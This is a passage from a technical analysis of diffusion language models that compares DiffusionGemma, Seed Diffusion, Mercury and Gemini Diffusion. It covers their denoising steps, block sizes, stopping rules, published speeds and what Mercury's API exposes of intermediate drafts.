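*One Block Ahead* (2026), which builds on DiffusionGemma, explains that acceptance lasts for only one pass. In the next pass, the network scores all 256 positions again, and the sampler ranks them again and draws a new token for each position it accepts. A word can therefore disappear because the new draw produces a different one, or because its position is no longer accepted and receives noise. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) calls the second case a revoked acceptance.

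Other samplers for random-token diffusion can leave a token unchanged. *RES* (2026), a paper on speeding up such models, gives a general rule in which each position takes a predicted token, keeps its current one or receives noise. DiffusionGemma's algorithm has no option to keep a token, so a word stays on the canvas only if the sampler draws it again on every pass.

From the second pass onwards, the sampler stops and returns its prediction if the average entropy across the canvas is no higher than 0.005 and the prediction is identical to the previous pass's. If no earlier pass meets both conditions, it stops at the 48th pass and returns that prediction.

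Every canvas therefore takes at least two passes, and the last pass before an early stop only confirms the text. The sampler can also stop while some words are still uncertain. An average entropy of 0.005 over 256 positions allows a total of 1.28, almost 13 times the limit for accepting tokens. If 255 positions are certain and one is split almost evenly between two words, the average is only 0.0027. The sampler can then stop, and the answer contains whichever word scores slightly higher. Some words in the answer may never have been accepted on the canvas, so a log of accepted tokens could miss them.

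Once a canvas is finished, the network processes it one more time. In this pass, each position can draw only on the text before it, whereas during refinement it could also draw on the text after it. The software adds the results to the cache and starts the next canvas with new random tokens and a self-conditioning signal of zero. A word abandoned during refinement can therefore affect later canvases only through the finished text. Generation ends when a canvas contains an end-of-turn token.

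### About 13 passes per canvas

DiffusionGemma averages 19.74 tokens per pass across seven benchmarks, or about 13 passes for each 256-token canvas. Google's researchers report an average of 12 denoising steps, which is consistent because their tokens-per-pass figure also counts the extra reading between canvases. The model card's range of 15 to 20 tokens per pass corresponds to 13 to 17 passes for a full canvas.

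The number of denoising passes varies with the task. When the model writes out its reasoning, a canvas takes an average of 9.1 passes on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 9.4 on HumanEval (short programming tasks), 15.1 on GPQA Diamond and 17.1 on Codeforces (competitive programming problems). Harder problems generally need more passes, and among problems of similar difficulty, code tends to need fewer than ordinary prose.

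The number of passes also varies with how strongly the tokens depend on each other. Google's researchers gave the model two tasks that used the same logical rules and each asked for 20 binary digits. In the first, each new digit depended on the two digits before it in the answer. The model took 7 passes and settled the digits roughly from left to right. In the second, each digit depended only on digits in the prompt, and the model took 4 passes. The first task probably took more passes because a digit stays uncertain until the digits it depends on have settled, so the sampler can accept fewer positions in the early passes.

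Tokens per pass can understate how quickly the model settles a canvas when answers are short. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, answers without written reasoning average 239 tokens, less than one canvas. The model takes 14.4 denoising passes per canvas, close to its usual number, but produces only 9.0 tokens per pass. The network processes all 256 positions even when the answer needs only 20, and the count leaves out everything after the end of the answer. A 20-token answer that takes 10 passes therefore yields 2 tokens per pass.

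Anyone running DiffusionGemma can change the settings behind all these figures, so two services that use it may generate text differently. Google's researchers recommend the sampler but note that the model can work with others. In a test without early stopping or sharpened probabilities, they found that quality improved steadily up to 48 passes and only slightly beyond that. The canvas length can also change, and they used canvases of 128 tokens when fine-tuning the model on medical questions.

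### Seed Diffusion's adjustable blocks

ByteDance's *Seed Diffusion* explains that the software caches the network's results for each finished block, as with DiffusionGemma, and reuses them to generate later blocks.

Block size is tied more closely to training in DiffusionGemma than in Seed Diffusion. Google trained DiffusionGemma on canvases of 256 tokens. ByteDance avoided training Seed Diffusion for specific blocks so that it could divide the text in any way during generation. ByteDance could therefore change the block size in the serving software without retraining the model. Nothing public shows whether the demo always used the same size.

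This flexibility makes caching riskier. If a network reads a whole text at once, its internal results for an early word depend partly on the words that follow. But the software caches the results for an early block before the later blocks exist, so they may differ from what the network would compute from the whole text. ByteDance's researchers acknowledge that caching could introduce a bias. They report no significant loss of quality, which they think is probably due to fine-tuning on selected generation orders, but they give no figures. DiffusionGemma has less of this problem because its network read earlier canvases from left to right during training, as it does during generation.

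ByteDance chose the block size by weighing the time each pass takes against the number of tokens it produces. A larger block increases both, and speed is the number of tokens divided by the time. The following example uses invented numbers.

| Block size | Tokens per pass | Time per pass | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 10 ms | 800 |
| 64 | 12 | 12 ms | 1,000 |
| 128 | 14 | 18 ms | 778 |

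A block size of 64 positions works best here. With 128, the longer pass adds more time than the extra tokens save. The best size also depends on the hardware and on how confident the model's predictions are, so a different GPU or more training could change it.

ByteDance measured how the time per pass grows with block size, relative to a block of one token, and says it used this analysis to select the optimal size. It doesn't give the size it selected, the number of passes per block or the number of tokens gained per pass.

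Even less is public about how the sampler chooses tokens within a block. ByteDance mentions a "strategic sampling strategy" when describing the trajectories used in training, but doesn't explain it. It does say that the network can never predict a mask, so each prediction is an actual token.

ByteDance also left out carry-over unmasking, in which a masked model copies the visible tokens of its input directly into its output. Without it, Seed Diffusion's network predicts a token for every position, including those already filled in. Together with the edit training, this makes revision possible. But ByteDance doesn't say when the sampler replaces a visible token. It might do so whenever the network gives another token a higher probability, only when that probability is very high, or only in certain passes.

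The stopping rule is equally unclear. The sampler must fill every mask in a block, but it could then stop or make further passes to check and correct the text. The number of passes could be fixed in advance or depend on the text.

### Mercury's load-adaptive engine

Khanna and colleagues write that Mercury produces an answer from coarse to fine, with the network improving it by "modifying multiple tokens in parallel". They don't give a step count, a block size, or rules for selecting tokens and stopping, and it isn't clear whether the Mercury Coder models generate in blocks at all. The word "modifying" suggests that the model can revise its earlier choices, but it could also describe a model that only replaces placeholders.

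The Mercury paper describes a proprietary engine that runs the model and "can automatically navigate the speed/quality trade-off under production workloads". The engine also batches requests dynamically, so it can regroup them as the workload changes.

Batching alone affects how long users wait and how much text a GPU produces in total. It shouldn't affect the quality of an answer, apart from tiny numerical differences. If the engine really trades quality for speed, it must change how the model computes the answer. If it doesn't switch to another network, the obvious options are to change the maximum number of passes, the confidence a token needs before the sampler accepts it, or the block size if there are blocks. Any of these would probably change the number of passes.

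The same request might therefore receive, say, 20 passes at a quiet time and 10 at a busy one. This is an inference, but it makes economic sense because each pass uses computing power that other requests could use, which matters most when the GPUs are busy. Khanna and colleagues don't say what the engine adjusts or how often, and Inception might instead choose one setting for each type of workload and leave it unchanged. If the engine does adjust the number of passes from moment to moment, a customer who repeats a request could get a different trajectory and a different answer even with the same model and random seed.

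Indirect evidence suggests that a later model, Mercury 2, varies the number of tokens it accepts per pass depending on the text it is generating. Google's DiffusionGemma team tested it in July 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. In some tests, Mercury 2 got stuck in a reasoning loop and produced 50,000 tokens without a valid answer. It generated these failed responses so quickly that they raised its average speed. A sampler that accepts more tokens when the network is confident would speed up in a loop, because repetitive text is easy to predict. A sampler with a fixed number of tokens per pass should generate loops and ordinary answers at about the same speed. Differences in hardware or server load could also explain some of the speed difference.

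The same tests can't settle whether Mercury 2 adapts to load. The team ran two rounds about two weeks apart and got consistent speeds, but these were estimates from many requests, which could hide changes in individual ones. Steady speed also wouldn't rule out adaptation, because an engine could maintain its speed by running fewer passes when its GPUs were busy, while the quality fell.

### What is known about Gemini Diffusion

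Brendan O'Donoghue, one of the leaders of the DiffusionGemma project, also worked in the team that released Gemini Diffusion. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Text Diffusion*, gave step counts for three prompts to the older model:

| Request | Passes |
|---|---|
| The first 100 digits of pi | 4 |
| FizzBuzz, a standard beginner's programming exercise | 18 |
| Quantum mechanics explained in one paragraph | 31 |

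The digits of pi take up about 100 tokens, so the model produced roughly 25 tokens per pass. O'Donoghue explained that it could do this because it had memorised the digits. The other answers took longer, and he said the model itself determined when it had finished.

He also showed the model revising an answer. The prompt was an arithmetic problem whose solution is 39, and the model put its answer before the working. The answer was 60 after the first pass and 49 after the second. After the third, the working was complete and the answer had changed to 39. The model then needed a few more passes to fix other parts of the text. This confirms that Gemini Diffusion could replace tokens it had already filled in. On its product page, Google DeepMind says only that the model corrects errors during generation.

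O'Donoghue gave two other figures, but neither is a stated setting of Gemini Diffusion. In the talk, he used 24 passes for 256 tokens to illustrate how diffusion reduces the data a chip has to move. On the podcast The Information Bottleneck, he mentioned "ten or twenty steps" for 256 tokens while discussing diffusion samplers in general.

DiffusionGemma can fill some of the remaining gaps, especially about the starting state. In his introduction to text diffusion, O'Donoghue noted that other kinds of noise exist, then said that generation begins with random tokens from the vocabulary. He didn't explicitly say that this applied to Gemini Diffusion, but he was introducing his team's work, and DiffusionGemma starts the same way. Gemini Diffusion therefore probably started from random tokens too. It likely also gave fresh noise to some positions between passes, because O'Donoghue said on the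 podcast that, as far as he knew, most of the best samplers do so.

The block size is harder to infer because O'Donoghue said a canvas could hold hundreds or thousands of tokens, depending on the model. This also makes his step counts harder to interpret. If the paragraph on quantum mechanics fitted into one block, that block took 31 passes, more than twice DiffusionGemma's average. If the blocks were smaller, the 31 passes may have covered several of them.

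DiffusionGemma's exact rule for accepting tokens is weak evidence of how Gemini Diffusion accepted them. Google's researchers credit the rule's entropy limit to a paper they date to 2026, and Gemini Diffusion appeared in May 2025. Conference papers often come out long after the work is done, so the team could have used the rule earlier, but it could just as easily have used a different one.

The numerical settings are even less informative, because Google reduced DiffusionGemma's entropy through distillation, and thresholds such as 0.1 and 0.005 make sense only for a model with similar confidence. The networks also differ in origin. DiffusionGemma comes from Gemma 4, whereas Gemini Diffusion branched off from the architecture of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, according to the conference organiser's summary of the talk (AI Engineer, 2026).

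The stopping rules may differ too. DiffusionGemma stops when its predictions meet two fixed conditions that the sampler checks. O'Donoghue said that developers can train a model to determine for itself when it is finished. He may have been loosely describing the same method, since training makes the predictions more confident, so they meet the conditions sooner. Or he may have meant that Gemini Diffusion had learned to produce a separate stopping signal. He said that quality generally improved when the model was allowed more passes, so the team could set some kind of limit, but he didn't give its value.

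### What each developer has disclosed

In this table, "inferred" means the evidence supports a conclusion that the developer hasn't stated directly. The Mercury column covers only the Coder models in the 2025 report.

| | DiffusionGemma | Seed Diffusion | Mercury Coder | Gemini Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step count | **Published:** about 12 per canvas, plus one pass for the cache; maximum 48 | **Undisclosed** | **Undisclosed**; **inferred:** may vary with load | **Published** for three prompts: 4, 18 and 31; average and maximum **undisclosed** |
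| Block size | **Published:** 256 tokens | **Undisclosed**; **published:** adjustable without retraining | **Undisclosed**, including whether it uses blocks | **Undisclosed**; **published:** it does use blocks |
| Selection rule | **Published:** lowest entropy first, with a limit of 0.1 | **Undisclosed** | **Undisclosed** | **Undisclosed**; **inferred:** some positions receive fresh noise |
| Revision | **Published:** possible until the canvas is finished | **Published** as an aim of training; **undisclosed** when it happens | **Inferred:** possible, but the wording is ambiguous | **Published:** shown in an example; the rule is **undisclosed** |
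| Stopping rule | **Published:** average entropy of at most 0.005 and an unchanged prediction, or 48 passes | **Undisclosed**; **inferred:** not before all masks are filled | **Undisclosed** | **Published:** depends on the answer; the exact condition is **undisclosed** |

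## Published speeds and what they imply about step counts

All three companies publish speeds in tokens per second, but they mostly don't disclose step counts. Calculating step counts from those speeds also requires the time one pass takes, which is public for DiffusionGemma but not for any of the three commercial systems.

### Who measured what

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks commercial AI models, measured the Mercury Coder speeds by testing Inception's service with its own unpublished coding prompts, and Khanna and colleagues reported the results. The speeds of the later models come from Inception itself. Ermon gave the speed of Mercury 2, Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* gives the speed of Mercury 2.5, and *Inception представила Mercury 3* repeats the company's figure for Mercury 3, the newest model.

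Gemini Diffusion has three published speeds. Google DeepMind gives an average that excludes a fixed overhead. Simon Willison got a lower speed when he tried the demo the day after its launch, and The Decoder reported a higher one, citing O'Donoghue.

| Model | Tokens per second | Hardware | Measured by | Workload | Left out of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury Coder Mini | 1,109 | H100 | Artificial Analysis | Coding prompts, about 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out | Time before the first token |
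| Mercury Coder Small | 737 | H100 | Artificial Analysis | Same | Same |
| Gemini Diffusion | 1,479 | Not stated | Google DeepMind | Average over its reported benchmarks | 0.84 seconds of overhead |
| Gemini Diffusion | 857 | Not stated | Willison | One request for a simulated chat app | Not stated |
| Gemini Diffusion | Up to 2,000 | Not stated | O'Donoghue | Programming tasks | Nothing, by his account |
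| Seed Diffusion | 2,146 | H20 | ByteDance | Eight public code benchmarks | Not stated |
| Mercury 2 | 1,009 | Blackwell | Inception | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,107 | "Widely-available NVIDIA GPUs" | Inception | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mercury 3 | 1,068 | NVIDIA, type not stated | Inception | Not stated | Not stated |
| DiffusionGemma | 1,479 | One H100 | Google | Average over seven benchmarks, one request at a time | Processing of the prompt |

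Gemini Diffusion and DiffusionGemma share the figure of 1,479 by coincidence. The benchmarks differ, and the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* also gives 1,456, which the team calculated from the average tokens per pass and a separately measured pass time. The report's abstract rounds both figures to about 1,500.

The overhead could explain most of the gap between Google's figure for Gemini Diffusion and Willison's. If the overhead is the same for every request, an answer of *n* tokens takes 0.84 + *n*/1,479 seconds. A 100-token answer would average only about 110 tokens per second, while a 1,700-token answer would take almost 2 seconds and average about 855, very close to what Willison saw. A small web page with its code could reasonably be that long, but he doesn't give the length or explain what the demo's speed display counted.

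O'Donoghue's figure of 2,000 tokens per second is harder to reconcile with the product page. He said it included overhead such as processing the prompt and running safety checks. At that speed, the model would produce 1,680 tokens in 0.84 seconds, so with 0.84 seconds of overhead it could average 2,000 tokens per second only on answers longer than 1,680 tokens. Either he was describing long programs, or the overhead was smaller in his tests.

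### Independent measurements in 2026

Outsiders have measured Mercury 2 several times, with very different results.

| Measured by | Tokens per second | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,009 | Blackwell GPUs |
| Artificial Analysis, as Google's team retrieved it in July 2026 | About 987 | Median; hardware not disclosed |
| Google's DiffusionGemma team, July 2026 | 489 | Two benchmarks, high reasoning effort |
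| Same team | 600 | Seven benchmarks, high reasoning effort |
| Same team | 547 | Seven benchmarks, medium reasoning effort |
| Artificial Analysis, after the release of Mercury 2.5 | 794 | Hardware not disclosed |
| Artificial Analysis, late September 2026 or after | 455 | Hardware not disclosed |

Google's team couldn't time the model directly, because OpenRouter returned the number of input and output tokens and the total time for each request, but no breakdown of that time. As the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* explains, the team then fitted this equation to the results, separately for each benchmark:

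total time = α · input tokens + β · output tokens + γ

Here α is the time to process an input token, β is the time to generate an output token, and γ is a constant for network and other fixed delays. The speed is 1/β, which excludes fixed delays, unlike a speed calculated by dividing tokens by total time. However, the averages still include the looping answers that inflated Mercury 2's speed. Google's researchers suggest that their results fall so far below Inception's because of differences in hardware, serving software and test questions.

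The last two rows come from the Spanish and German editions of Artificial Analysis' *Inception*. Both list Mercury 2.5, so a new model release doesn't explain the drop from 794 to 455. According to Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2 API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, the firm's current speed figure averages single requests with longer agentic tasks, in which a model works through several turns. This differs from the coding prompts of 2025. The same page lists infrastructure changes, load balancing and updates as factors that can alter a provider's speed.

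Mercury 2.5's measured speed varied less, at 728 and 746 tokens per second in the same two editions. Both figures are about two-thirds of the 1,107 that Inception reports. ByteDance's figure of 2,146 has no comparable outside measurement.

### Why the figures don't form a ranking

In the abstract of *Seed Diffusion*, ByteDance's researchers call their model significantly faster than Mercury and Gemini Diffusion. Under the chart that compares the three, however, they write that a direct comparison is difficult because Artificial Analysis tested Mercury on H100s with a private dataset, while Google averaged Gemini Diffusion's speed over mixed tasks on unknown hardware. They add that instructions restricting the answer's format can raise the measured speed.

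Google ran DiffusionGemma on many benchmarks with the same GPU and settings, so its results show how much speed depends on the task. When the model writes out its reasoning, it averages 951 tokens per second on Codeforces and 1,866 on GSM8K. The choice of benchmark alone can therefore nearly double a model's measured speed. Fixed formats also help, and when Google's team asked the model to extract a person's details into a record with prescribed fields, it finished in two passes. It took three to correct a program, mostly by copying the original.

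Hardware can also change the result. The DiffusionGemma team cites an early test by Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models, in which DiffusionGemma generated up to 2,000 tokens per second on an NVIDIA RTX 6000. ByteDance names the type of GPU it used but not how many it used for each answer.

Batching also affects published speeds, because it usually raises the total number of tokens per second but slows each answer. Google's figure describes a single request on an otherwise idle GPU. In Google's tests, DiffusionGemma produced more text in total than Gemma 4 with speculative drafting until about 32 requests ran at once, after which Gemma 4 produced more. Google hadn't yet optimised DiffusionGemma for such loads. ByteDance doesn't state how many requests it ran at once. If its 2,146 tokens per second were the total for four simultaneous answers, each user would get only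 about 537.

A less obvious problem is that measured speed depends on when timing starts. Khanna and colleagues describe Artificial Analysis as timing the output from the first token. (Their definition divides time by tokens, which would give seconds per token, presumably a slip.) For an autoregressive model, this excludes little more than the time spent processing the prompt. But if a diffusion model delivers its first block all at once, it also excludes every pass spent on that block. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens in four blocks of 250, at a quarter of a second per block. It takes one second in total, but only 0.75 seconds pass between the first token and the last, so its measured speed would be 1,333 tokens per second instead of 1,000. Khanna and colleagues don't explain how Mercury delivered its text or whether Artificial Analysis allowed for this.

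### Speed and waiting time

Even an accurate speed doesn't show how long a user waits. ilSoftware.it pointed out in its report on Mercury 2.5 that the time before the answer begins also matters for voice and interactive applications. For reasoning models, that time includes the reasoning.

Artificial Analysis lists 4.26 seconds for Mercury 2.5 to produce a 500-token answer: 3.59 seconds before the first answer token and about 0.67 seconds for the answer itself. Doubling the model's output speed would save only about a third of a second on the answer, plus any time saved on reasoning.

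Inception reports a total response time of 1.7 seconds for Mercury 2, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. The article doesn't give the length of the answer. Artificial Analysis lists Mercury 2 at 8.92 seconds for 500 tokens, but Inception may have used easier questions or a lower reasoning setting.

In the Mercury Coder report, Khanna and colleagues give two different average latencies for Mercury Coder Mini on Copilot Arena, a platform where programmers choose between code completions from different models. The latency is 25 milliseconds in the text and 0.25 seconds, ten times as much, in the table. The table is probably right, because the text also describes the model as about four times faster than GPT-4o Mini, which the table lists at 0.84 seconds. That is 3.4 times 0.25 seconds but almost 34 times 25 milliseconds.

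### From speed to passes

For a single answer, speed depends on how much text each pass adds and how quickly the passes follow one another:

tokens per second = tokens per pass × passes per second

DiffusionGemma generates about 1,500 tokens per second at 20 tokens per pass, which works out to 75 passes per second, or about 13 milliseconds each. Google measured 13.56 milliseconds per pass with a prompt of 4,096 tokens and an answer of 1,024. A pass takes longer when the model has more earlier text to take into account.

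If Mercury Coder Mini also ran 75 passes per second, its speed of 1,109 tokens per second would mean about 15 tokens per pass, and a 1,000-token answer would need about 68 passes. If each pass took only 5 milliseconds, the model would run 200 passes per second and produce about 5.5 tokens per pass, so the same answer would need about 180 passes. The table repeats the calculation for the other models. The calculation assumes that each published speed refers to one answer at a time and that the measured time includes all the passes.

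| Model | Tokens per pass at 5 ms | Passes per 1,000 tokens at 5 ms | Tokens per pass at 13.3 ms | Passes per 1,000 tokens at 13.3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury Coder Mini | 5.5 | 180 | 14.8 | 68 |
| Mercury Coder Small | 3.7 | 271 | 9.8 | 102 |
| Gemini Diffusion | 7.4 | 135 | 19.7 | 51 |
| Seed Diffusion | 10.7 | 93 | 28.6 | 35 |
| Mercury 2 | 5.0 | 198 | 13.5 | 74 |

Both pass times are plausible. Gemma 4 writes 204 tokens per second when it generates them one at a time on the same GPU, so each of its passes takes 4.9 milliseconds. A DiffusionGemma pass handles 256 positions and takes 2.8 times as long. Part of the extra time comes from its mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains 128 small sub-networks, and each token uses 8 of them, plus one that all tokens share. Different tokens on a canvas use different sub-networks, so the GPU has to load about 84 per layer. Seed Diffusion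 avoids this delay because it is a dense network, in which every token uses all the weights. The sampler takes another 3 milliseconds of each DiffusionGemma pass, and Google wrote it with standard software components to make it easy to modify. Inception uses custom GPU code, which may be faster. Pass times also vary with the size of the network.

We can't infer step counts from speed alone, even within a single product line. Mercury Coder Mini is 1.5 times as fast as Mercury Coder Small. Small could take the same number of passes as Mini, each 1.5 times as long, or it could take 1.5 times as many passes of the same length. Inception calls Small the larger model, so longer passes probably account for some of the difference, but we can't tell how much from the speeds.

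By Inception's account, Mercury 3 runs at a speed comparable to Mercury 1's despite being more than 40 times larger, which would normally make each pass slower. Inception could have made up for this by using newer GPUs, using more GPUs per answer, running only part of the network for each token, or getting more tokens from each pass. Only the last would reduce the number of passes. Inception's headline speeds for Mercury Coder Mini and its three successors all lie between 1,009 and 1,109 tokens per second, which suggests that the company may tune each release to reach about 1,000. If so, the headline figure is partly a product decision and is even weaker evidence of how the model generates text.

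The number of passes each token goes through also depends on how many blocks the model divides its answer into. If Mercury Coder Mini needs 68 passes for 1,000 tokens and writes them in four equal blocks, each block gets 17 passes, whereas a single block would put every token through all 68. An observer would then see four times as many steps in each token's history, at the same speed.

### What would settle the step count

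The β in the equation from Google's team is the time per output token, which equals the time per pass divided by the tokens per pass. Timing more requests would give a more precise β but wouldn't separate those two quantities. A model that takes 5 milliseconds per pass and produces 5 tokens has the same β as one that takes 15 milliseconds and produces 15 tokens.

Either the average pass time during the speed test or the total number of passes for a timed answer would be enough to calculate the average number of tokens per pass. The closest published figures for a commercial model are O'Donoghue's step counts for three Gemini Diffusion prompts, but the model's speed of 1,479 tokens per second is an average over other tasks. If the paragraph on quantum mechanics, which took 31 passes, had taken half a second to generate, each pass would have lasted about 16 milliseconds. With the same pass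 time, the model would have averaged about 24 tokens per pass on the benchmarks.

Knowing the size of the network and the type and number of GPUs would give only an upper limit on the number of passes. The hardware has to read the weights it uses from memory on every pass, which sets a minimum pass time. Mercury Coder Mini takes about 0.9 seconds to generate a 1,000-token answer, so if reading the weights took 4 milliseconds, it could make at most about 225 passes. The Copilot Arena latency of a quarter of a second similarly limits short completions to at most 50 passes if each takes 5 milliseconds, or 18 if each takes 13.3 milliseconds. Network delay and prompt processing use some of that time, so the actual limits are lower.

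An outsider could also look for regular intervals in response times. Answers that fill the same number of blocks should differ in duration by whole multiples of the pass time, so the durations of many such answers might cluster at those intervals. However, variable internet delays would probably obscure intervals of 5 or 13 milliseconds, and batching would disturb them further. Counting intermediate texts would be more direct, if the interface sends one for every pass.

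## What the public interfaces show of the intermediate text

Of the three commercial systems, only Mercury has a documented way to receive unfinished text through an API. Customers who turn on the `diffusing` option get a series of drafts before the final answer. *Streaming & Diffusion*, in Inception Labs' developer documentation, still described the option for Mercury 3 in November 2026. Gemini Diffusion and Seed Diffusion offered the public only web demos. DiffusionGemma can show far more than any of them, but only to people who run the model.

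### Mercury's diffusing option

By default, Mercury's API sends the answer only when it is complete. With streaming turned on, it sends the answer in chunks while the model is still working. Each chunk holds a finished block of text, rather than the one or few tokens a conventional model usually sends. With `diffusing` also turned on, each chunk instead holds the full text as refined so far.

Suppose the bakery sentence fits into one block and the server sends a draft after each of the three passes. The squares again stand for open positions, though Inception doesn't explain how these appear in a real draft.

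| Chunk | Ordinary streaming | With `diffusing` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bakers open the shop at six. | The □ □ □ shop □ □ . |
| 2 | | The bakers opens the shop □ □ . |
| 3 | | The bakers open the shop at six. |

The API puts the text in the same field in both modes, so the receiving program must keep track of which mode is on. It appends each new chunk in ordinary streaming but replaces the previous chunk in diffusing mode. Logging software written for conventional models would append the drafts and store garbled text beginning "The □ □ □ shop □ □ .The bakers opens". Inception Labs' *Inception Python API library* describes a helper that assembles streamed answers automatically but doesn't mention diffusing mode. The library also gives access to the raw stream line by line, which is safer for anyone who wants to keep the drafts.

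Inception's sample code for web pages is designed to show the drafts as an animation. It overwrites the displayed text with each new draft and keeps none of the old ones. It also discards any draft that arrives in two parts, because it tries to read each part as a complete message and fails. This hardly matters on a screen, because the next draft follows within milliseconds and most screens can't show every draft. They refresh about 60 times a second, while a model that takes 5 milliseconds per pass could send 200 drafts a second. But a developer who adapted this code to store the drafts would lose the ones that arrived in two parts.

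Sawyer Birnbaum, Inception's chief of staff, announced the API and the option to receive intermediate drafts in *Introducing the Inception API*, a few weeks after the first Mercury models appeared. He wrote that the noisy tokens in these drafts don't count for billing. Otherwise, a 1,000-token answer that arrived in 70 full-length drafts would be billed as 70,000 tokens. Outside developers soon used the option. The PyPI page for *llm-inception* describes a plugin for a command-line program that displays Mercury's drafts as an animation, and it dates version 0.2.1 to 7 May 2025.

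Inception presents the streaming option as a visualisation and doesn't promise a complete record. Its documentation refers to streaming the model's "intermediate denoising steps", which suggests that the drafts come from the real process. Elsewhere it calls the result a "diffusion effect", a description that would still fit if the server skipped some passes or cleaned up the noise before sending it.

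### Blocks and noise

The documentation adds some evidence that Mercury generates text in blocks. The 2025 technical report left open whether the Coder models do this, but Birnbaum wrote that diffusing mode streams "blocks of noisy tokens" from Mercury Coder Small. The later models probably use blocks too. Ordinary streaming cannot take back text that the customer has already received, so the start of a long answer must be final before the rest is finished. Fixed blocks would produce this behaviour, but so would a server that refined the whole answer at once and released the beginning as soon as it stopped changing.

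The drafts could also help show whether Mercury starts from masks or random tokens. If the first draft contains unrelated words, word fragments and characters from several scripts, the model probably starts from random tokens. Repeated placeholders or blanks would suggest masks. This evidence wouldn't be conclusive. Software often drops special tokens such as masks when it converts tokens to text, so a masked draft might look like a very short text. The server could also replace masks with random characters to make a better animation.

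### What the API returns

As of August 2026, Inception Labs' *Create a chat completion* lists the fields that requests and responses can contain. The table below covers streamed responses because diffusing mode works only with streaming.

| Information | Documented for streamed responses |
|---|---|
| Text of the draft or answer | Yes |
| Tool calls (requests to run a function in the customer's software) | Yes |
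| Response ID, model name and creation time | Yes, with the time in whole seconds |
| Reason for stopping | Yes: normal end, length limit, tool call or content filter |
| Numbers of input, output and reasoning tokens | On request, in an extra chunk at the end |
| Summary of the reasoning | On request, in the final chunk |
| Number of the pass or block | No |
| Positions that are already final | No |
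| Tokens, as opposed to text | No |
| Confidence or log probabilities | No |
| Random seed | No |
| Maximum number of passes or other sampler settings | No |

Without pass numbers, a customer can't tell whether a draft is missing. If drafts 1, 2 and 4 arrive, they look like a complete series of three. The token counts don't help, because they measure the length of the answer and the reasoning, not the number of drafts or passes.

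Drafts are harder to compare without token positions. When *opens* becomes *open* in the bakery sentence, every later character moves one place to the left. A program can identify the change by lining up the unchanged words on either side, but this is much harder in an early draft, where most of the text may be noise and few words match. To recover the tokens from the text, the customer would need Mercury's own tokeniser, and even then some texts can come from more than one sequence of tokens.

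Log probabilities show the probability the model assigned to each token. A conventional model produces one for each output token, and together they give the probability of the whole answer. In a diffusion model, a position that goes through 12 passes has 12 sets of probabilities. If Inception added a single confidence value per token, it would have to choose which pass to take it from. A value from the last pass could be misleading, because the model might give *open* a probability of 99% once the rest of the sentence is in place but only about 50% one pass earlier.

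Customers can't switch off the randomness in chat answers through the documented settings either. Many conventional APIs accept a temperature of zero, at which the model always picks the most likely token, but Mercury's chat API accepts only values from 0.5 to 1. If a customer requests zero, the API uses 0.75 with Mercury 2 and 1 with Mercury 2.5 and Mercury 3. The API also returns a warning, but the documented format for streamed chunks has no field for it. A customer who requests zero in diffusing mode to get steadier drafts may therefore get the most random setting without noticing.

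The published list of fields isn't entirely reliable. Its chunk format omits the token counts, although the same page explains that an extra chunk contains them. Inception Labs' FAQ also uses different names for some of the token counts than the list does. The server might therefore send fields that Inception doesn't document.

Requests can also include parameters that Inception doesn't list. The `extra_body` field accepts any name and value, and the documentation describes its contents as "extra parameters passed to the model". In principle, these could include a seed or a limit on the number of passes. The Python library can also send unlisted parameters and read unlisted fields in the response. Libraries for other APIs have similar features, so these features aren't evidence that hidden controls exist.

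A customer could try a seed anyway, but getting no error would prove little, because the server might ignore parameters it doesn't recognise. A better test would be to send the same long creative prompt 20 times with one seed and 20 times without. If the first set of answers were identical and the second varied, the seed would almost certainly be working.

Inception documents a `realtime` option for applications that need the answer to start sooner, but doesn't explain how it works. The option might only give the request priority, or it might use smaller blocks or fewer passes, which could alter the drafts in ways that customers can't see. Keeping the setting the same across requests would make their drafts easier to compare.

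By November 2026, Inception Labs had added a new token-limit field to the chat API, with a maximum of 131,072 tokens for Mercury 3. The temperature range hadn't changed. The sample response contained the same fields as in August, with no seed, pass number or log probabilities. Their absence is only weak evidence that Inception hadn't added them, since a sample may leave out optional fields.

### Reasoning and tool calls

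Inception describes drafts of "the full text" in its documentation but doesn't specify whether that includes the model's reasoning, which could take up most of the generation time. When Artificial Analysis timed 500-token answers from Mercury 2.5, more than four-fifths of the time passed before the first answer token arrived. If most of that time went on reasoning and the drafts covered only the answer, a customer would see less than a fifth of the process.

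The chunk format has no separate field for reasoning text, so the reasoning must appear in the same field as the answer or not at all, unless the server sends an undocumented field. Customers can request a summary of the reasoning, but Inception doesn't guarantee one, and the API may mark it as complete, unavailable or skipped. Another option makes the API wait until "all reasoning summaries" are ready before it ends the response, which suggests that a separate process writes them while the model continues. The summaries are also finished text and contain no drafts.

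Intermediate text could also matter for tool calls. In one of Inception's examples, Mercury 2 works as a receptionist for a fictional dental clinic and can book, move or cancel appointments. If the model first drafts a cancellation of appointment 12 and then changes the number to 17, the clinic's software should act only on the final version, but the earlier draft could be useful to someone investigating a mistaken cancellation.

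The documentation suggests that customers don't see such drafts. Tool calls have their own field, and according to the list of fields, their arguments arrive "chunk-by-chunk", as they do in OpenAI's format. Software that joins these chunks needs each one to be final, because joining complete drafts of the arguments would produce an invalid instruction. However, this description covers streaming in general, and the documentation for diffusing mode doesn't mention tool calls.

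### Counting and timing the chunks

A customer could investigate these questions with a fairly simple test program. It should use the raw stream and record when each line arrives, since the API's own timestamps are in whole seconds. It should also turn off automatic retries, because the Python library retries some failed requests up to twice, and each retry starts a new generation.

The test could begin with 100 requests for answers of about 1,000 tokens each, at the lowest reasoning setting so that the model spends nearly all the time on the answer. The answers would total about 100,000 output tokens. In September 2026, Inception's free tier allowed that many per minute, and they cost about 8 cents at Mercury 2's price.

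Let *C* be the number of different drafts in one answer and *T* the time it takes to generate them. If the server sends a draft after every *k* passes, and each pass takes τ seconds, then

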